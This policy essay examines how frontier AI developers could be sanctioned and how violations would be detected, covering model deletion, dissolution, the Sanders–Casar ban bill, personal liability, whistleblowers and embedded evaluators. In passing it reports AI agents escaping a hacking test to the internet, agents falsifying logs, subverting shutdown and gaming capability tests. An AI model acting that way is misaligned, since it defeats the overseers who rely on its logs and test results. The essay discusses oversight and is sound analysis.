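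The suppliers have interests of their own. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Google also competes with it. A supplier might comply reluctantly to protect its investment, or too eagerly to hurt a rival. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, so no outside supplier could switch it off. A smaller developer could rent from several providers at once or through a shell company, unless providers had to verify their customers and report very large orders.

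Sanders has also proposed limiting the industry's supply of computing power. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI. Existing data centres would keep running, and the halt would apply to careful and careless developers alike, so the bill would slow the whole industry rather than act as a sanction.

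### Deleting the model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has repeatedly made companies delete models. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition, had to delete the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with their photos. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without proper consent, and paid $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete customers' images and any models derived from them.

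These companies were not frontier developers. The FTC argued that they should not keep what they had made from improperly obtained or misused data. That argument applies well to a prohibited training run, because the violation directly produces the model. It applies less well to a badly isolated test, since the developer would have had the model anyway.

To carry out a deletion order, a developer has to erase the weights from its data centres, backups and partners' servers, and an executive might have to certify this under oath. Checking that every copy is gone is much harder, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The developer could also use the model's answers to train a successor before the deadline. It would keep its data, code and expertise in any case, so it could train a similar model again, probably at lower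 cost.

Deletion is also permanent, which is a problem if the developer later wins its appeal. A court could hold an encrypted copy until the appeals end, but that would leave one more copy that somebody could steal.

### Dissolving the company

Dissolution is the most drastic sanction against a company. Delaware's attorney general can already ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, and OpenAI Group is incorporated there. The court can then appoint someone to wind up the business and sell its assets.

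Dissolving a company may not end its AI project. A developer's chips, staff and models are valuable to its rivals, so if the dissolution allowed an ordinary sale, the dangerous model might pass to another owner. The staff can also move together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. To end a project, a court would have to dissolve the company, order the model deleted and perhaps restrict what the former managers could do next.

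The threat of dissolution is least believable against the largest companies. Dissolving Alphabet over a violation in its AI division would also end Google's search engine, email and phone software. A law that let a court close the division or separate it from the company would be more credible.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines several of these sanctions and would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill's definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader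 definition that included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so.

The bill would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, which could also decide whether a system was safe to deploy. Because the pause has no end date, Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department.

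The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence.

Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison. Companies that broke the rules or tried to get around them would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Their summary mentions no lighter penalty for companies, which makes the sanction less credible, because a judge who could only dissolve a company or do nothing might well do nothing about a moderate violation.

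#### Would the ban cover existing systems?

The strictest part of the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of six "precursor" characteristics, which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason objects that this would outlaw the models frontier developers use today. The sponsors themselves said when they announced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is also a listed trait.

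The objection is strong. A ban on possession would cover finished models as well as new training runs, and "could lead to" has no obvious limit. The clause is also hard to reconcile with the department's task of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, because a company would need permission to possess the model while removing them. The definition of superintelligence itself less clearly covers current systems. Models can now prove difficult theorems but still do much ordinary office work badly, so a court would have trouble deciding whether a model exceeds human ability in general.

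If a law can dissolve a company, the company should be able to tell in advance whether its conduct is legal. It can calculate before training begins whether a model will reach 10^25 operations, but it may discover a precursor trait only by testing a model it already has. The bill would be fairer if it required companies that find a trait to report it and stop using the model, and dissolved only those that concealed the trait or kept using the model.

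Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, also objects to the ban, but because he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years.

#### The sponsors' case

Sanders and Casar argue that developers have already lost control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites the break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, along with the companies' earlier promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate it safely, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development", and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say that none of the companies has taken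 meaningful steps to keep these promises, and present their bill as a way to hold the companies to them.

That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had already announced two pauses that summer. But OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended. The sponsors' best argument is that a company in a race should not make that decision alone. Some people in the industry agree. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong".

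Cappelletti thinks the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The sponsors would still have to define the term, which appears once in their current bill, without a definition.

### A ladder from warning to dissolution

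A regulator needs both mild and drastic sanctions, because it will seldom use a drastic one if that is all it has, and mild ones alone can't control a determined violator. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed arranging sanctions in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings, civil penalties and criminal penalties, and finally the suspension and loss of a licence at the top. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the company does not cooperate, and moves down again when it does.

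Ayres and Braithwaite reasoned that companies have mixed motives. Some managers obey because they think it right, and early punishment can turn them against the regulator. Others obey only when disobedience is expensive, and they exploit a regulator that never punishes. Starting gently and escalating when necessary deals with both. The severe sanctions at the top also make persuasion more effective, because a company knows what will follow if it refuses. The many steps in between make each escalation believable.

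For a frontier developer, the ladder might look like this:

| Step | When the authority would use it | How the developer gets back down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning with a deadline | A late or incomplete safety document | Files the document |
| 2. Compulsory outside audit | An ignored warning or an unexplained incident | Fixes what the auditors find |
| 3. Daily fine | A known fault left uncorrected | Corrects the fault |
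| 4. Stop order on one test or training run | A missing safeguard that could harm outsiders | Shows that the safeguard works |
| 5. Licence suspension, covering all frontier training and internal use of the newest models | A breach of a stop order | Passes a full inspection |
| 6. Loss of computing power and deletion of the model | A prohibited training run, or evasion of a suspension | Applies for a new licence without the model |
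| 7. Dissolution | Deliberate and repeated evasion | No way back |

Market exclusion could accompany any step from step 4 up, but it should not replace a stop order when the danger comes from the developer's own tests. Existing law covers the lower half of the ladder unevenly. The Commission can request information and impose fines, and Illinois will require audits, but no authority has a dependable version of steps 4 to 6. The Sanders–Casar bill would add a licence and the top of the ladder, but little between them.

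### Could a regulator climb the ladder fast enough?

Ayres and Braithwaite's method assumes that the regulator and the company will meet many times, and that the company will do limited damage while the regulator finds out whether it will cooperate. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. The EU gives a company at least 21 days to respond before fining it. If a regulator began with a warning and allowed 21 days before each escalation, it would need 126 days to reach the seventh step, and court challenges could add years. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a developer would make as much progress in those 126 days as it previously made in more than eight months.

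The regulator can avoid this delay by matching the first step to the danger. Braithwaite presumes that regulators should start at the bottom, but lets them start higher when they have good reasons. A late document would still lead to a warning, but an agent that had reached the internet from a hacking test would justify a stop order the same day. The calculation at the start showed that a two-week halt can be worthwhile even if the project is very probably safe.

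Starting with a high step could discourage developers from disclosing problems, as heavy fines could. The authority could reduce this effect by issuing no order to a developer that voluntarily stops the test and promptly reports the problem, and by reserving the higher steps for developers that carry on or conceal it.

An official who can halt a project on weak evidence could also halt one for bad reasons. To limit this risk, an emergency order could expire after 14 days unless the authority convinced a judge to extend it. The developer would lose at most two weeks to an unfounded order, and the authority could stop a dangerous test without first winning a lawsuit.

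## Should individuals be punished as well as companies?

Every step on that ladder punishes a company, and the people who chose to break the rule might lose little. Some lawmakers therefore want personal sanctions too, such as fines, bans from the industry and prison. Their argument has three premises:

1. Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine.
2. Executives decide whether the company breaks the rule.
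3. A person cannot pass on a prison term or an industry ban to somebody else.

If all three are true, a personal sanction reaches the decision-maker and a corporate fine mostly does not.

Executives' shareholdings vary by company, and so does the amount they would lose if their company were fined. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, received no shares, so a fine would have cost him little directly. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and would bear roughly $130 million of a $1 billion fine. A board can also dismiss an executive whose decision led to a fine, although Altman returned to OpenAI after its board dismissed him in 2023.

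Whether executives make the decision depends on the violation. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so somebody senior has to approve it. But prosecuting the on-call staff who missed warnings and let OpenAI's test continue in June would punish people who probably had little say over deadlines, staffing or the design of the test.

A company can often pay an executive's fine but not serve their prison term. Delaware, where OpenAI Group is incorporated, lets a company reimburse officers who acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think their conduct was unlawful. A ban is harder to shift to the company, but a banned executive could advise a rival informally or work in another country.

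The argument also needs a fourth premise, that punishment is reasonably likely. A 1% chance of 20 years in prison is an expected sentence of 73 days, while a 25% chance of one year is an expected sentence of 91 days. A short sentence may therefore deter more than a long one if prosecutors are much more likely to obtain it.

Prison has a clear advantage over a fine when a founder cares more about winning the AI race than about money, because the founder could not lead the race from prison.

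### Twenty years for building superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set a maximum of 20 years in prison for anyone who tries to violate or get around its ban or its pause on advanced AI. Sanders and Casar call this "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", but the penalty for developing an atomic weapon is heavier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as amended in 2004, sets a minimum of 25 years for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing one without authorisation. A separate federal offence, helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power, carries a maximum of 20 years.

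The Atomic Energy Act treats other violations more leniently:

| Offence | Required mental state | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| Running a reactor without a licence, or helping to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad without permission | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to injure the United States or benefit a foreign nation |
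| Breaking a safety rule when building or supplying a reactor, if this could significantly impair a basic component | Knowing and wilful | Up to 2 years |

No American court appears to have convicted anyone of building an atomic weapon. The best-known recent cases under the Act involve passing on information or expertise. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, received five years in prison in 2015 for giving nuclear weapons data to an undercover FBI agent who posed as a Venezuelan official. In 2017 the engineer Allen Ho received two years for helping a Chinese state company obtain American expertise in making reactor components, reportedly in the first prosecution under the provision on producing nuclear material abroad. Jonathan and Diana Toebbe, who tried to sell secrets about submarine reactors, received about 19 and 22 years in 2022.

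Governments also tightly control plutonium and enriched uranium, and few private groups could build a bomb without them. These cases therefore don't show that the threat of prison has stopped private groups from building bombs.

A company that secretly trained a model to be superintelligent would resemble the bomb-maker, but the comparison fits other AI offences less well. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon partly by its principal purpose, so nobody builds one by accident, whereas an AI developer may learn what a model can do only after training it. A company that skipped a required safeguard on an otherwise lawful project would be more like the reactor supplier, who faces at most two years in prison. The bill's 20 years is a maximum, so a judge could give a shorter sentence for skipping a safeguard, but the same maximum would apply to someone who broke only the temporary pause.

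The sponsors' summary does not specify what the defendant must have known. American courts usually require some guilty knowledge even if a criminal statute doesn't mention it. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the defendant faced up to ten years in prison for owning a rifle that could fire automatically. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made it a machine gun, in part because the penalty was so severe. Because the maximum here is 20 years, a court would probably require proof that an executive knew the model had the prohibited capabilities. Proving a knowing breach of the compute threshold would be easier, because developers know that figure in advance.

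### Who at the company knew?

Even a modest sentence is hard to obtain if no single person had all the facts. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' message board in May, on-call staff handled the June alarm, and other people handled the July compromise. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury convict the Bank of New England by adding together what different employees knew. A jury cannot convict an individual that way. A court can treat an executive who deliberately avoided the facts as if he had known them, but the prosecutor must prove that he avoided them deliberately.

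Autonomous AI makes the problem worse. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study of British and EU regulation partly funded by Microsoft, argues that regulators hold people responsible on the assumption that those people can foresee and control what their organisation does. When an AI agent chooses its own methods, they are less able to do either. Regulators have nonetheless rejected autonomy as an excuse for organisations. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system flagged benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority replied that an organisation is responsible for the systems it deploys.

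#### The American answer: responsibility by position

Under American food and drug law, executives can be convicted without proof that they knew about a violation. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in a Baltimore one in 1971, and wrote to him about both. When they found rodents in Baltimore again in 1972, the government prosecuted both the company and Park. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates.

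In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodent contamination in a company warehouse. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors have to prove that an executive had the authority to prevent a violation or promptly correct it and failed to do so. They don't have to prove that he intended the violation or knew about it. An executive can argue in defence that he was powerless to prevent it.

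Park's fine was $250, but later penalties have been heavier. In 2007, three executives of Purdue Frederick, which marketed the painkiller OxyContin in misleading ways, pleaded guilty to misdemeanours over that marketing and agreed to pay a combined $34.5 million. Jack and Peter DeCoster, two executives of an Iowa egg company, were each sentenced to three months in jail after the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. An appeals court upheld their sentences in 2016.

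Congress would have to write an equivalent offence for AI. If it had required developers to isolate hacking tests, prosecutors could have charged whoever had authority over OpenAI's tests when they resumed in July, without having to prove that this person knew about the message board.

It is harsh to convict somebody of a crime without proof that they knew about it. Three justices dissented in *Park*, partly because they thought the jury got too little guidance on whether the defendant was at fault. The doctrine is easier to defend when maximum sentences are low and the safety rule is clear, and it would be a poor basis for a 20-year prison term.

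#### The British answer: named duties

Britain's Senior Managers Regime requires firms to set out who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong. It began with banks in March 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and the firm must file a statement of that person's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulator must prove they did not.

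By April 2023, seven years after the regime began, regulators appear to have fined only two senior managers for breaching its conduct rules. Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, paid about £82,000 for failing to supervise a supplier properly before a computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. Later cases have also been rare. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley, with a £1.1 million fine, for approving a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. It is a separate criminal offence to make a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison, but nobody seems to have been prosecuted for it.

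The small number of cases could mean that the regime works or that regulators find it hard to use. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main financial regulators, surveyed firms for an evaluation it published in December 2020, and about 95% of them said the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group. The regime also creates a lot of paperwork, and in July 2025 the government proposed to halve the burden.

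Abarca's case is the most useful precedent for AI. A named manager for test security at Anthropic would have had a personal reason to check its testing partner's set-up. A developer could also name one person to report incidents and another with the authority to halt a run. Naming these people takes little effort, and it might have helped in June even without a fine, because the on-call staff would have known whom to wake.

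### Florida's suit against Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman and five of the company's entities as defendants. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said Altman had been "very central" to pushing some of ChatGPT's features, according to GDN Online. Florida accuses the defendants of negligence and of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's safety, among other things, and seeks damages, an injunction and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI denied enabling violence and pointed to its safety measures, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026).

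Most of the suit is about harm to users, especially children, but one allegation concerns development. Florida claims that OpenAI brought forward the release of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement, cut months of planned safety evaluation to about a week, and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove that Altman made those decisions himself, the case would support the premise that executives make such decisions. To hold him personally liable, Florida would generally have to show that he took part in the wrongdoing, not just that he ran the company.

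The court has not yet reached that question. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, July 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), his motion cites the Hugging Face break-in and argues that OpenAI's leaders have themselves asked the government "to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026,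 *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The suit doesn't seek prison or an industry ban, and OpenAI might be able to reimburse Altman for some of what he had to pay. An injunction could put him at greater personal risk, because courts can jail company officers who knowingly defy their orders. Proving that an executive ignored a written order is also much easier than proving what he knew about a message board.

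Florida has also opened a criminal investigation, which began after prosecutors reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. That investigation is about how a customer used the product, so it would not test whether an executive can go to prison for breaking a development rule.

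### Would staff stop reporting problems?

The main drawback of personal liability is that it gives people a reason to keep quiet. Florida's complaint quotes an OpenAI employee who said of the GPT-4o launch, "We basically failed at the process." An engineer who expects such a remark to become evidence against a colleague may not make it. Reed and colleagues describe a similar incentive for companies to monitor little, since close monitoring creates evidence against them and without it they can plausibly claim ignorance.

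People who work in computer security have already had a similar worry. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, after a major hack. The commission used employees' internal warnings about weak security as evidence that the company's public statements were misleading. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024 and the commission dropped the rest in 2025, but by then Brown had been a defendant for two years, partly because of what his colleagues had written.

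One reply is to grant immunity to people who report promptly. Denmark did this for aviation in 2001. Air traffic controllers and pilots had to report safety incidents, but those who did so within 72 hours were generally safe from punishment unless they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. In the first year, reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 to more than 900. Reports of aircraft flying too close together, a type of incident that is harder to overlook, roughly tripled. The law introduced immunity together with a penalty for not reporting, so these figures don't separate their effects.

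The other reply is to punish only concealment. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, learned in 2016 that hackers had taken data on 57 million users and drivers, while federal regulators were investigating an earlier breach. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not have to show that he had caused the hack or could have prevented it.

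An offence of concealment also makes intent easier to prove, because someone who deletes a log or signs a false report usually knows what they are doing. It would not have covered OpenAI's staff in June if they simply misjudged an alarm, which is reasonable because prosecuting honest mistakes would discourage the reports a regulator needs. However, the offence would leave a serious gap for prohibited training runs, because an executive could announce one openly and escape punishment.

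Lawmakers could limit prison to concealment, knowingly carrying out a prohibited run and defying a stop order. A fine or temporary ban would be enough for a named manager who was careless about test security. Anyone who stopped the test and reported the problem within 72 hours would be immune from personal sanctions for carelessness, but the company would still have to fix the fault and pay for the damage.

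## How would a violation be detected and proved?

A prosecutor who charges an executive over a training run, or an authority that wants to fine the company, has to show that the law prohibited that run. A violation is provable if the rule depends on a specific fact, the fact leaves evidence that investigators can obtain, and competent investigators who see that evidence would usually agree. A limit of 10^26 operations comes close to meeting these conditions, but a ban on "superintelligence" does not.

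### Where should the law draw the line?

Lawmakers can define a forbidden model by what it could do to the world, how well it performs on tests, or how much computation went into training it.

| Definition | What an investigator must prove | How a developer could stay just inside the line | How quickly the line goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, such as "superintelligence" | The model exceeds human ability in general, or could cause the named disaster | Leave the model weak at some tasks and hire experts to dispute the rest | Slowly, because it contains no number |
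| Measured capability | The model reaches a set score on a specified test | Train it to do badly on the test, or stop testing early | Quickly, because new tools and methods can improve a finished model |
| Compute threshold | Training took more than a set number of operations | Split the run, or train more efficiently | Within a year or two |

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), argues that a ban on AI capable of causing human extinction would be enforced too late, because only the extinction would prove the breach. That is slightly too strong, since courts convict dangerous drivers who have not hit anyone. But speeding is known to cause crashes, and there is no similar record for AI. To prove that a model could carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", as one of the definitions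 by Sanders and Casar requires, a prosecutor would have to rely on experts predicting something that has never happened, and the company would hire experts who disagreed.

The essay proposes banning measurable precursors instead, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help. It bases this on nuclear control, citing figures such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is inexact, because nuclear inspectors use those amounts as detection targets, and a state that diverted 7 kg would still break its agreement. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, whereas an AI model's dangerous abilities are much harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on such a test, it is hard to tell whether training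 just taught it to game the test.

Whether a developer has broken a rule can depend on how compliance is measured. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Suppose the law prohibited a developer from improving its models at more than 1.5 times their historical rate. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic would therefore have broken the law under some methods but not others. The law could settle this by specifying one method in advance, but developers would then know which measurement to keep low.

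Computation is easier to measure, but it is a weaker guide to danger than many people assumed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the computation used had typically been too high. A ban on training above 10^26 operations would have missed most of these models. An authority that relied on outsiders' estimates might also have accused a developer that had stayed below the limit, so it would need the company's own records.

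Compute thresholds also become less useful as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, a developer could match it with about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and with less than 10^25, the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, after about 15 months.

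The most practical rule would use the amount of computation to decide who must notify the authority and admit inspectors. It would attach the heaviest sanctions to specific acts, such as training a model without notifying the authority, switching off required monitoring or resuming a test after a stop order. An investigator can prove these acts without proving how intelligent the model was.

### What can developers, auditors and employees reveal?

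#### The developer's own reports

A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, but it also chooses what to write in its reports. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

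The public wording was more reassuring than the private version, but an authority would struggle to prove it false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A reporting rule could narrow this gap by requiring companies to file the estimate, its range and the underlying data, so that a misleading summary would contradict the company's own filing. The rule would help less when a company omits incidents altogether, as California alleges OpenAI did with most of its incidents.

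#### Audits

California does not routinely check compliance with SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation point out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. Investigators would therefore have to establish which version applied at the time of the alleged violation. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a draft federal bill that defines a category of "independent verification organization".

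An auditor can sample past tests and check whether the promised monitoring was on. An annual audit is less likely to catch a fault that lasts only two weeks, and it would come too late to stop the affected test. Auditors also have trouble finding a project that isn't in the records they receive.

#### Whistleblowers

Employees can report violations that don't appear in the records. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result.

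Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 2010 Congress created a similar programme for securities law. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases with sanctions above $1 million, and by September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. A 2018 study led by the accounting researcher Andrew Call found that enforcement began sooner and penalties were higher when whistleblowers were involved, although whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward in stronger cases.

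SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects, but only when sanctions exceed $1 million. A similar reward would add little in California, because SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is too low to qualify under the SEC's rules. The EU's maximum fine for a company with OpenAI's projected 2025 revenue is about $390 million, and the same percentages of that would come to between $39 million and $117 million. A reward that large could matter even to an engineer whose shares would lose value if the company were caught.

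Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 from just two people. An AI authority would need staff to sort tips. It should also reduce the reward for anyone who waits for a violation to grow before reporting it. Whistleblowers have to recognise a violation before they can report it. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board in May, but a reward would have produced a report only if somebody had understood what the board meant.

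### Can evaluators inside the company fill the gap?

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model during training, read internal discussions and question staff, so they could notice a missed warning while there was still time to act on it. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

METR has tested part of this idea at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. An effort of this size was enough to investigate one question but far too small to monitor the whole company.

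Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers.

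On 15 October, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

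On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that test AI models or study their inner workings: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The agreed scope is a particular weakness for detecting violations because it can exclude the decisive weeks, as OpenAI's terms for METR's summer investigation did.

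Redactions make it harder to use the evaluators' findings as proof. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full version, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic has a good reason to keep research secrets from its competitors, but that reason applies much less to an authority with secure storage and a legal duty of confidentiality. A law could let developers redact the public report and still require evaluators to send the full version to the enforcement body.

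*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the industry, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its November reports are some evidence against the first objection, because they contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's public report and disclosed how much the company had removed. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a developer that fears a damaging report could end a voluntary arrangement, whereas a bank cannot end its supervision when supervisors find a problem.

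Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Investing this much alongside Anthropic could make it harder for Accenture to show that it is financially independent of the company it evaluates.

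### What do logs, chips and electricity show?

Internal records are usually the best proof, because they show what happened and who knew. But staff can delete messages, and agents can falsify logs, as METR found in a small share of the transcripts from OpenAI's tests. To help protect the logs, the developer could send the authority a short digital fingerprint of each day's logs. If anyone changes a log later, it will no longer match the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the log was accurate when it was written, so investigators would also compare the log with records that other companies hold, such as cloud bills.

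Chips are easier to track than software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. It describes a system in which developers announce large training runs in advance and cloud providers check for that notice before supplying the computing power. This check would catch an undeclared run on rented chips, but not one in the developer's own data centre.

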